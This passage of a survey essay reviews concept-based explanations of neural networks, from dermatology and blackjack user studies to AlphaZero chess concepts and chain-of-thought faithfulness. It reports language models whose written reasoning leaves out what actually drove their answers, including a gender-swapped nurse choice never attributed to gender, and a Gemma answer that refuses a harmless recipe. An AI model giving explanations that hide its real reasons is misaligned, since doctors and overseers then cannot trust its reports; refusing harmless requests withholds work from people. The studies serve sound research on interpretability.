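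Each player used one of two models. The better one suggested the right move 98.9% of the time. The researchers trained the weaker one on a deck whose aces and sevens had a different design, and it suggested the right move 81.3% of the time. (The paper also gives 96.4% for this model, but that is its concept accuracy.) The table shows the players' accuracy, leaving out the groups that also saw saliency maps.

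| What players saw | Better model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and fixed concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Changeable concepts, player changed none | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Changeable concepts, player changed some | 83.8% | 84.3% |

The first two rows each have 13 players per model, and the last two rows split another 13, so most of the differences could be due to chance. Players who saw fixed concepts did better than those who saw only the move (p = 0.042), but this was a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold. Changing concepts had no significant effect on accuracy.

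Players relied too little on the better model's advice. Someone who always took the suggested move would have been right almost 99% of the time, well above the accuracy of any group in the table. Fixed concepts reduced this under-reliance, raising agreement with the model from 79.8% to 84.5%.

Furby and colleagues worry that players who changed concepts trusted the model too much, because their agreement with it rose from 76.7% to 83.3% after the changes, while their accuracy improved only with the weaker model. But the model recomputes its suggestion from the values a player enters, so some of the extra agreement may be agreement with the player's own opinion. For example, a player who enters a wrong card total can turn a right suggestion into a wrong one and then agree with it.

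Players seemed to learn when to intervene. They changed correctly predicted concepts less often as the games went on, but kept making about two changes per hand where the model had misidentified the cards. Still, only 23 of the 52 players who could change concepts ever did so, an even smaller share than in Bogani and colleagues' studies.

Two other studies of lay people tested different uses of concepts. Bogani and colleagues discuss one by Das and colleagues (2023), in which people played a game alone, then with concept-based explanations, then alone again. They improved more with the explanations than without, so concepts may be useful for teaching as well as for advice, though each group had only 15 people. Furby and colleagues describe a system by Mysore and colleagues (2023) that recommends documents based on concepts in a user's profile. When users edited these concepts, the recommendations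 became 20% to 47% more accurate. These users had an advantage over blackjack players because they knew better than the system what they wanted to read.

### Dermatology clinicians who could correct the model

In Furby and colleagues' second study, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth that can resemble melanoma. A concept bottleneck model gave a second opinion, along with 22 concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", which the clinicians could adjust with sliders. The model was right on seven of the ten photographs.

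Seven of the 12 clinicians changed at least one concept. Together they made 93 changes, on about 32 of the 120 photographs they assessed, and only 14 changes altered the model's diagnosis. The changes usually made the concept values more accurate, but the accuracy of the model's diagnoses mostly stayed the same or fell. Among the lay players, too, correcting concepts improved only the weaker model's suggestions.

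Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighs the concepts differently from the clinicians. This can happen even if both mean the same thing by each word, because concept alignment concerns what a concept responds to, not how much it should count. In the earlier melanoma example, the model gives streaks more weight than an irregular network. A dermatologist who considers an irregular network decisive might set it to 1 and streaks to 0, expecting a clear warning, but the model would give a melanoma probability of only 0.52.

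Different weights are one possible explanation, but the list may also have lacked a sign that mattered, or the predictor may have relied on leakage that the changes erased. The clinicians also weren't always trying to correct the model. Furby and colleagues classify 45 of the 93 changes as adjustments, in which a clinician moved the same slider several times or chose a middle value, often to see how the model would react. Such experiments can teach a clinician about the model without improving its diagnosis.

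Clinicians agreed with the model's diagnosis on 81.8% of the photographs where they changed nothing, and with its original diagnosis on 65.6% of those where they changed something. Since the model was right on 70% of the photographs, Furby and colleagues conclude that interventions help clinicians match their trust to the model's accuracy, and that clinicians who don't intervene trust it too much.

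The figures don't justify this conclusion. Clinicians may intervene mainly where they already doubt the model, in which case low agreement is the reason for the intervention rather than its effect. An agreement rate close to the model's accuracy is also weak evidence of warranted trust. If a model is right on 70% of the pictures, a clinician could agree with it on 70% while accepting some of its wrong answers and rejecting some of its right ones.

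The changes also did not bring clinicians and the model closer to agreement. Clinicians agreed with the model's final diagnosis 65.6% of the time, the same rate as with its original one. Furby and colleagues report a rise to 78.1%, but they also count clinicians as agreeing when they match any earlier answer the model gave for the photograph. There are only two possible diagnoses, so a clinician who has made the model switch from one to the other counts as agreeing whatever she decides.

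The clinicians' own diagnoses were right 78.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the model, and those who had intervened did about as well as those who had not (78.6% and 78.0%). The study doesn't show that the concepts caused the clinicians' advantage over the model, because it had no group of clinicians who worked alone, saw only the model's diagnosis or saw concepts they couldn't change. The clinicians might have done just as well without the model. With 12 participants, the study could have detected only very large effects.

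### Dermatologists who saw the signs by name

Larger studies have tested whether experts benefit from just seeing the concepts, without being able to change them. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) had 14 dermatologists annotate established diagnostic signs, such as grey patterns or white lines, in 3,611 magnified images of melanomas and harmless moles. A model learned to detect these signs and diagnosed melanoma whenever it found at least two that indicate it. Its explanation listed the signs and marked where they were.

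Then 116 clinicians diagnosed images in three phases: without help, with the model's diagnosis, and with the diagnosis and its explanation. The researchers measured each clinician's balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of melanomas and moles identified correctly.

| | No help | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and named signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
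| Agreement with the model | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The model's diagnosis improved the clinicians' accuracy, but the explanation added no significant benefit. With the explanation, 52 clinicians did better, 34 did worse and 30 did equally well. Yet their trust in the model rose by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%, and both increases were highly significant.

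The paper's title presents these increases as an achievement. They would be one if clinicians had previously trusted the model too little, but then their accuracy should have risen with their trust. They also accepted more of its wrong diagnoses. That increase of about five percentage points was not significant, but the confidence interval extends to almost 11 points, so the study can't rule out a serious problem. (Some of these matches aren't due to reliance, since a lesion that fools the model can also fool a clinician.)

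Clinicians' trust ratings did not closely follow the model's reliability. In the last phase, they could see the model's confidence, but their average trust was almost the same when it was high (6.95) as when it was low (6.96). Their ratings depended far more on whether the model's answer matched their own, averaging 7.55 when it did and 4.80 when it did not.

The clinicians might also have trusted the model because it reasoned as they did. To measure this, Chanda and colleagues compared the signs that a clinician had chosen without help with those the model listed for the same lesion:

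overlap = 2 × (signs chosen by both) ÷ (signs chosen by the clinician + signs chosen by the model)

If a clinician and the model each choose two signs and share one, their overlap is 2 × 1 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The average overlap between clinicians and the model was 0.27, about as low as between two clinicians (0.28). When a clinician and the model agreed on the diagnosis, trust was slightly higher if the signs they chose overlapped more (correlation 0.087).

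The following year, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) found a benefit. In this study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with only the model's diagnosis and then with an explanation as well. The explanation raised their balanced accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, or just under half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist. As before, the results varied, with 34 dermatologists improving and 20 getting worse.

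The researchers offer several reasons why this study succeeded where the earlier one had not. The model was more accurate, and the dermatologists only had to make a diagnosis, without also rating their trust and confidence. The explanations were also shorter, giving only the sign detected with the highest confidence, whereas the earlier ones had listed every detected sign, including doubtful ones. A usable explanation may thus need far fewer concepts than the limit of 32 that lay people's preferences suggested.

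In both studies, participants always saw the explanations last, on images they had already seen. A second look at a lesion may improve a doctor's diagnosis or confidence even without an explanation. The researchers argue that doctors seldom remember individual medical images, but the evidence they cite comes from radiology. A control group that saw the images twice without explanations would have shown whether the second look alone had an effect.

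The 2025 result also doesn't show why the explanations helped. In the 753 diagnoses with eye-tracking data, dermatologists disagreed with the model 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. If the model was right more often than the dermatologists, they could have improved just by following it more often. They also looked longer at the screen when it showed an explanation, so they may have examined the lesion again and found something they had missed.

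Whatever the reason for the benefit, it did not depend on the explanation being faithful to the model. To make the model more accurate, the researchers had added a separate output for the diagnosis, trained partly on images without annotated signs. The diagnosis no longer followed from the signs as it had in 2024, and the explanation could name a sign that had played no part in the diagnosis. A list of signs from a different program might have helped the dermatologists just as much. The study is therefore better evidence for showing experts relevant signs than for showing them how a model reached its answer.

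Evidence from other medical fields is more limited. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, found six studies that tested concept-based explanations with clinicians and describes their results as promising. In the largest, 46 participants rated explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality as useful in 75% of cases. In prostate imaging, ten radiologists rated maps of influential image regions poorly, and a companion study found that such maps did not help radiologists detect lesions. Seven radiologists who used interactive concepts reported better understanding and trust, and scored the images more accurately. According to the review, this contrast suggests that the type of explanation matters, but the studies also differed in design, and ratings of usefulness do not show that clinicians made better decisions.

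### Over-reliance and what reduces it

An explanation can encourage over-reliance just by making an answer look well founded. A dermatologist who reads "melanoma, because of grey patterns" may look for grey patterns, find something that could pass for them and stop looking. Concepts give her something to check, which can make over-reliance easier to avoid than with a bare answer, but only if she checks it.

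The design of the interface may therefore matter as much as the explanation. According to Kraft and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) observed that users often accepted wrong suggestions unless the interface prompted them to think about the case first. Kraft and colleagues tested a similar idea with eight professionals who mark brief disturbances of sleep in overnight recordings. The AI either helped from the start or reviewed the recording after the professional had marked it. When the AI was used for review, adding explanations to it improved how well the professionals identified the disturbances by a median of about 30%.

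That comparison used the standard the AI was trained on, which favours anyone who follows the AI. The explanations also showed which signals had influenced the AI, not named concepts. But the order of work could be tested with concepts too. A dermatologist could record the signs she sees before looking at the model's list, then compare the two. This would take longer, and most of the sleep professionals preferred to have help from the start, so people's preferences may again be a poor guide to what makes them accurate.

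### Do senior experts benefit more?

An explanation in professional terms should be most useful to someone who can judge it. In the 2024 study, Chanda and colleagues found that clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin lesions under magnification, tended to gain somewhat more from the explanations, though the correlation was weak (0.2). Those who rarely used dermoscopy did best with the AI's diagnosis alone and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added.

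This could mean that less experienced clinicians were confused by signs they could not recognise. It could also be chance, because a group that does unusually well in one phase will tend to do worse in the next. The 2025 study by Chanda and colleagues found no link with experience, but it measured experience as years in dermatology, while the earlier study used clinicians' reports of how often they used dermoscopy. A doctor can work in dermatology for many years and seldom use dermoscopy.

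Other kinds of explanation have produced the opposite result. According to Kraft and colleagues, Gaube and colleagues (2023) found that less experienced clinicians benefited most, while experienced ones did not benefit significantly. Experienced clinicians may already know the information in the explanation.

Seniority may change how doctors use an explanation more than how much they gain from it. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians who used a system that shows how a patient's risk has changed and which measurements influenced it most. Junior doctors used it to structure their own analysis. Senior doctors explored the data more actively and tried to find faults in the system's reasoning, which took them slightly longer. Overall, the doctors became more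 confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

If senior dermatologists treat concepts in the same way, they will be more likely than juniors to notice that a model's "streaks" are really hairs. Junior doctors can learn more from a list of signs but are less able to tell when it is wrong, so they may most need a check on wrong advice. None of the studies with concepts had enough participants at each level of experience to show whether concepts give junior doctors that check.

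## What if the network uses ideas that experts have no word for?

The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' studies saw signs that their profession already had names for. But training rewards a network for correct answers, however it reaches them, so some of its accuracy may come from patterns that no expert has described. An explanation limited to named concepts would omit those patterns, and a bottleneck model limited to them might never become as accurate as the network.

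### Measuring what a list of concepts leaves out

In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) propose a measure called completeness for how much a list of concepts covers. They keep only the information about how strongly each listed concept is present in a layer's activations, then check how often the network can still give the right answer.

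As in TCAV, each concept is a direction in the activations. For each part of a picture, the method computes how closely the activations match each direction and sets low values to zero. A small additional network then turns these concept scores back into a full set of activations, and the later layers of the original network, which stay unchanged, compute an answer from them. Training adjusts only the additional network, to make the answers as accurate as possible. The result is

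completeness = (best accuracy from the concept scores − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (accuracy of the whole network − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose a skin-lesion network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and predictions based only on the scores for a dermatologist's list of signs can reach 80%. Completeness is then (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75, so the list accounts for three quarters of the network's advantage over guessing.

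A list of individually important concepts can still have a low completeness score. In an example adapted from Yeh and colleagues, a model answers "yes" whenever an odd number of three signs is present, and each sign appears independently in half of the pictures. Someone who knows only whether two of the signs are present has to guess the answer, because the third decides whether the total is odd. Any two signs therefore have a completeness of 0, and all three together have a completeness of 1. TCAV might miss these signs, because adding one changes the answer to "yes" in some pictures and to "no" in others.

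Because completeness compares two accuracies, a list of concepts could score 1 even if the answers based on it and the network's answers were wrong for different pictures. Leakage in the concept scores could also inflate completeness.

A complete list of concepts may not make sense to anyone. An analyst could count every unit in the layer as a separate concept. That list would have a completeness close to 1, but it would be the same table of numbers that meant nothing to the dermatologist. To avoid such lists, Yeh and colleagues' method for discovering concepts also rewards directions that differ from one another and whose best-matching image patches are similar. An expert is then more likely to see what the patches have in common, though she may still have no word for it. The researchers suggest that if a set of discovered concepts is highly complete but still looks incoherent to people,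 the network may be relying on something that is hard to explain.

### Human concepts in a chess program

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself, so it can't have copied human ideas from its training data. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and a search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. Chess players have a rich vocabulary, and it is easier to test a new idea in chess than in medicine.

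In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for known human concepts in the network. Programmers had already written formulas for many concepts, such as king safety and the mobility of the pieces, for the conventional chess engine Stockfish, so the researchers didn't need annotators. They added 116 concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They computed each concept's value for positions from human games, then trained linear probes to predict these values from the activations at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

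The researchers found many of the concepts in AlphaZero's network. The probes typically did poorly until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then quickly improved. When the researchers predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the number of pieces on each side, the weights for the pieces settled close to the values chess players use. The balance of pieces mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. Before he had seen the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, compared games between versions from different stages of training and found much the same order.

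This is strong evidence that a network can arrive at human concepts without learning them from people, but the match was imperfect. The probe for Stockfish's overall score was far too favourable to White in 12 test positions, in all of which White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero's network partly accounts for such exchanges, whereas Stockfish handles them in its search and not in its scoring formula. If so, "overall score" would mean a different quantity in each system. The researchers also acknowledge that probes can't establish whether AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose its moves.

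For most concepts, the probes stopped improving about halfway through the network's 20 layers, which suggests that the later layers compute something else. When the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation to search for patterns without starting from a list of concepts, most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. Human vocabulary seems to work least well for describing the layers closest to the choice of a move.

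### Looking for what human games lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract concepts that AlphaZero has learned and people haven't. They began with positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves, since the stronger version may have learned something relevant to those positions late in its training. For each position, they took from AlphaZero's search the line of play it chose and several worse ones.

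The researchers computed the network's activations for every position on these lines. They then looked for a direction *v* whose dot product with the activations *z* was higher on the preferred line than on the worse ones at every step. Of the directions that met this condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, which sets most entries to zero and keeps the concept simple. For plans meant to prevent something, they reversed the condition.

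Many directions found this way represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice:

- To test whether a concept was teachable, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. It had to understand chess but agree with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The students learned from some of the examples and took a test on others, where they did better than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.
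- To test whether a concept was new, they ran AlphaZero's own games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main directions from each. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more closely than those from human games, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. Even these may not be new to grandmasters. The test compares games rather than what players know, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could also pass. Schut and colleagues concede that a concept that passes may be closely related to known ones, such as giving up a piece for a long-term advantage.

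### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They next saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them, or told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

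| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grandmaster 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Grandmaster 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grandmaster 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

All four players improved. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But if each concept counts as one observation, eight increases and two decreases with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, though much less clearly.

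The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. All four players studied AlphaZero's solutions, so nobody knows how much they would have improved on the second set of puzzles without doing so. The puzzles were randomly split between the two tests, but with so few of them, the second set could well have been easier. The solutions may also have taught the players to look for strange-looking moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and reply that players at this level already look for such moves routinely.

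Their experiment with AI students gives some reason to take the possibility seriously, since students trained on one concept also improved on random positions. In a fairer test, some of the grandmasters would have seen AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

Even if the players learned the concepts, it is hard to say what they learned. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated the bishop to the same square. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. By the usual piece values, this trades nine points for six, but White comes out ahead because Black's king is weakened, and would be losing without the pawn move.

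Another puzzle for the same concept involves an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called the idea "useful" but "not natural", and improved from zero to two out of four on this concept. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. A player who has learned a concept this way may be able to use it in a game, but would find it hard to explain to a colleague or to say when it doesn't apply.

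The choice of players also limits the result. The researchers picked world champions because a learner can only take in ideas slightly beyond their current ability. An ordinary grandmaster might have learned nothing from the same puzzles. Similarly, a medical concept that only a few leading specialists could learn would be little use in most clinics.

### New biology or known biology?

Researchers also look inside scientific models in the hope of learning something new. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. Sparse autoencoders split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They produced more than 107,000 features from the two models, and between 29% and 59% of these matched entries in databases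 of known gene functions, pathways and interactions.

These matches are rediscoveries. They show that the models contain real biology and help check the method, but biologists learn nothing new about cells from them. The remaining features are harder to interpret. They could reflect unknown biology, differences in how laboratories prepared the cells, or meaningless mixtures. A missing match doesn't prove that a feature is new, because the catalogues are incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that by 2025 a database of short functional patterns in proteins contained only about 350 of them.

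A biologist who sees the name of a pathway on a feature might take the feature for the mechanism, when it only tracks genes that are active at the same time. Genes in the same process tend to be active together, so a feature can match the process without containing any information about which gene controls which. Kendiukhov looked for this information on 48 transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off, and found it for only five, even after a control with data from several tissues had slightly improved the result.

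*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports known and possibly new biology from the same model. The model predicts how much heat a nanobody, a small antibody fragment, can withstand. Some of the features linked to high stability responded to disulfide bonds, chemical links that biologists already knew were stabilising. Others pointed to amino acids whose effect on stability nobody had described, and the paper calls these candidates. To confirm one, a laboratory would need to replace it in a real nanobody and test whether the protein loses its shape at a lower temperature.

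A database match or a list of candidates is not a new finding that experts have confirmed. Toolmakers are fairly open about this. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for genome models, describes its feature analysis as a first step, not a validated tool for discovery. For a model of protein structure, *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) turns each proposed label into a prediction that could prove false. Biologists can test the prediction, and if it fails, the feature loses its label before anyone relies on it.

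### The case for new words

Schut and colleagues avoided the problem of language by teaching with examples alone. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people will eventually need new words for machine concepts. Been Kim also led the work on TCAV and co-authored both chess studies.

Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even a concept that looks familiar will differ on closer inspection. They give several reasons for coining words. Chess players can discuss a game quickly because they have words like "fork" and "pin" and don't have to describe each pattern every time. People can also combine a word with others, as in "houseboat". And a word stays in use only if it is general enough to be useful often and specific enough to be informative. The exact position of the chairs around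 one table has no name because hardly anyone would need one.

A new word could also make people less likely to read their own meaning into a number, which is a risk in all work with named concepts. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a language model that tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather call its concept "sentiment" with a small *M* for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. By the same logic, an invented name would have been less misleading for the direction that Janizek and colleagues' audit named "purpura", because nobody would have assumed it meant bleeding.

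Hewitt and colleagues added new words to Gemma, a Google language model, to show that this is feasible. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers gave each new word its own list and trained only those numbers, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers to requests that contained the word. The rest of the model stayed the same, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the new words.

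Two of the words conveyed human concepts to the model. With ordinary instructions, Gemma never produced answers of the requested length in the test, but it did so much more often when a new word replaced "ensure". The other word stood for variety. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number, compared with 69% for ten random guesses. This word made the guesses much more varied.

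Only the remaining experiment went from machine to person, the direction that matters to an expert. Gemma answered each request several times and graded its own answers. The researchers then used the contrast between the best and worst graded answers to train a word meant to stand for what Gemma treats as a good answer. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote in an effusive style. Asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused to give a recipe and warned about hazardous ingredients. Across 50 answers of each kind, Gemma's own grades averaged 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely" good and 3.2 for "extremely not" good.

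The refusal suggests that Gemma gives its lowest grades to refusals, and the researchers confirm that it often does. But the difference in grades is small, and it doesn't show that the new word works better than plain "good" would. The experiment also didn't test whether people learned the word. The researchers worked out part of its meaning by reading the answers and then described it in ordinary English, as effusive and rich in language.

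This supports an objection, which Hewitt and colleagues discuss, that existing words are enough if people combine them into longer descriptions. They grant that such a description may be possible for any concept, but reply that it would be too cumbersome to use. This argument about convenience is strongest for concepts that come up often. If a dermatologist sees a new pattern in one patient, a sentence and three example photographs may help her more than a word she has to memorise.

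Others expect the problem to disappear as larger models come to use language more like people do. Hewitt and colleagues expect the opposite once systems surpass people, because a system with unique abilities will probably have its own concepts too. The chess results partly fit their view. AlphaZero's network contained many human concepts, but the probe for Stockfish's "threats" became less accurate late in training, as AlphaZero grew stronger.

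### Should a medical model use concepts that doctors can't check?

For decisions about patients, there is a case for instead restricting models to concepts that experts can already check. Rudin's demand that high-stakes models be interpretable from the start lends some support to this. In the preprint of their chess study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) also consider inherently interpretable models important in high-stakes areas, but they add that building one is not always feasible and that the best-performing models are often not the most interpretable.

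The main argument for the restriction is that an unfamiliar pattern may be a discovery or a fault, and the two can look alike. A skin-lesion model that relies on surgical ink has found a pattern that predicts melanoma in its data. If the pattern had no familiar name, a dermatologist might mistake it for a subtle new sign. If the model relies on streaks, she can examine the lesion herself and compare what she sees with what her profession knows about them. Chess players face less of this difficulty because they can play an odd-looking move to see whether it works, and if the idea is wrong, they lose only a game.

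Restricting a network to concepts that experts can name can reduce its accuracy, by an amount that depends on the task. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models lost no accuracy on the knee X-ray task but lost some on the bird task. In Skirzyński and colleagues' robot task, even perfect corrections couldn't make up for a missing concept. In medicine, such a gap would mean wrong diagnoses that a less restricted model might have avoided. Doctors would also lose the chance to learn from whatever that model had found.

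Letting a model use concepts that experts have no word for preserves its accuracy, but experts can then no longer check its reasons. They have to rely on testing its results, which can miss a fault common to all the test data. Teaching experts the concepts could restore the check, but the only evidence that this works at the highest level comes from four chess players, each given a few dozen puzzles.

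A clinic could use a restricted model for diagnosis while researchers search an unrestricted one for new signs. Completeance scores would help them decide whether to search, since a score near 1 for the established signs would leave little to find. A candidate sign would have to meet the same requirements as the established ones. Dermatologists would need to agree on which lesions show it, which kappa can measure, and it would have to predict melanoma in patients from other hospitals and in photographs without ink or rulers. It would then need a name, which the dermatologists who had learned to recognise it would be best placed to choose.

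## If a model can explain itself in words, are inner concepts still needed?

Many experts now use neural networks in the form of language models, programs that produce text one piece at a time. A dermatologist can upload a photograph and ask for a diagnosis and the reasons for it. The answer may be that the lesion has streaks and a blue-white veil. If she objects that the streaks are hairs, the reply can withdraw or defend the diagnosis, which is not possible with a bottleneck model. Nobody has to choose a list of concepts beforehand or annotate thousands of photographs. If a model already gives reasons in her vocabulary, looking for concepts among its activations may seem unnecessary.

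A model's explanation is itself an output, so it may not describe how the model reached its answer. The network computes the words "because of the streaks" in the same way as it computes "melanoma". An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. Many models write their reasoning first, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This text can affect the answer, because the model processes it before answering, but it may still leave out what determined the answer.

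Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the applicants' genders, it chose the other applicant, now the woman, 70% of the time. In its explanations, it cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

### Good reasons need not be the real ones

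A hospital that judges a model by the quality of its explanations could miss that the model relies on shortcuts. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored the diagnoses of ten models and, separately, how well their written reasoning matched that of an expert panel. The two scores had a correlation of 0.85 across 3,033 combinations of case and model, and the paper concludes that this rules out superficial pattern matching. That conclusion seems too strong, because a model that reached the right diagnosis by a shortcut could still write down the textbook reasons for it and score well on both.

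*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) explains that better scoring can't solve this, because a checklist verifies only what a model states, and even a complete and correct statement may have played no part in producing the answer. To find out whether it did, researchers have to change something and see what happens to the answer, as in the causal tests of concepts in image models.

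### Stated reasons and measured effects

Matton and colleagues ran such a test on 30 medical licensing exam questions from the MedQA dataset. Each question described a patient and offered several answers. A language model, GPT-4o, listed the facts in each description, such as symptoms or test results, and rewrote the question with one fact missing. The models under test then answered every version 50 times, writing out their reasoning each time.

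The effect of a fact is the difference between the answers with and without it. If *p*(*a*) is the probability of answer *a* to the full question and *p*′(*a*) its probability when the fact is missing, then

effect = sum over all answers of *p*′(*a*) × ln(*p*′(*a*) ÷ *p*(*a*))

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and removing a fact lowers the probability of the first from 0.9 to 0.5. The effect is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) = 0.51. If the probabilities stay the same, the effect is 0.

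For each fact, Matton and colleagues also measured how often the explanations implied it had influenced the answer. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measurements. A score of 1 would mean that the models cited facts in proportion to their effects, and a score of 0 would mean there was no relation. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o scored 0.34, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.30.

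One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insists she is fat and refuses treatment. It asks for the best long-term management of her condition. The table shows three of the facts from the question.

| Fact in the question | Effect on GPT-4o | GPT-4o cites it | Effect on Claude | Claude cites it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is alert and oriented on arrival | 0.04 | 10% | 0.32 | 0% |
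| Her vital signs | 0.04 | 40% | 0.07 | 100% |
| She refuses further treatment | 0.02 | 44% | 0.10 | 96% |

The fact that the patient was alert had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. A doctor who read them would think the answer depended on the vital signs and the refusal, and would not expect it to change if the notes left out the patient's alertness.

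The scores are imprecise because the study used only 30 questions. The 90% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude and from 0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5, so the study can't establish which model is the most faithful. Matton and colleagues also say that their method can fail when facts are correlated. If either of two facts is enough for the diagnosis, removing only one won't change the answer, so both will look unused. GPT-4o's effects in the table are so small and similar that its score on this question may be mostly noise. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

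An expert also can't tell from a single score which reasons are missing. In a second test, on questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 again had the highest score, but its explanations more often left out the influence of a social bias, while GPT-4o's more often left out the effect of safety training. When asked which of two bake-sale volunteers was incompetent, GPT-4o declined to choose and said the question was ambiguous, but it often chose one when the researchers removed the detail that one man was rich and the other poor.

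More recent work on medical questions supports the same conclusion. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested several models on 150 exam questions and found that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. Perhaps a model that has already recognised the answer makes little use of the reasoning it writes down. The paper also notes that a model may give the same answer every time, or agree with other models, even when the reasoning behind the answers differs. A doctor therefore can't take a correct or consistent diagnosis as a sign that the stated reasons are the ones that produced it.

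*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) edited the clinical content of questions. In about 73% of the edits meant to change the case, the reasoning did not reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same. In one example, the reasoning still described the condition as "acute", the word used in the original question. This fault differs from Claude's omission because the explanation and the answer agree, but neither reflects the patient's details. It is also easier to catch, since a doctor who knows the patient can see that the reasoning describes someone else.

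Some researchers doubt that an omission always makes an explanation unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites one paper whose title states that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint the model received, and another whose title states that measured faithfulness depends on how it is measured. Any short explanation has to leave something out, just as a doctor's notes don't list every normal finding. But this doesn't justify explanations that nearly always omit the most influential fact and cite weaker ones.

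### Language models with a concept bottleneck

One way to connect words to inner states is to give a language model units with known meanings. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built two kinds of model this way in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. The first classifies texts, for example as positive or negative reviews. ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews, and a smaller model labels each training text with its similarity to each concept. The final answer is a weighted sum of the concept values, as in a linear bottleneck model for images.

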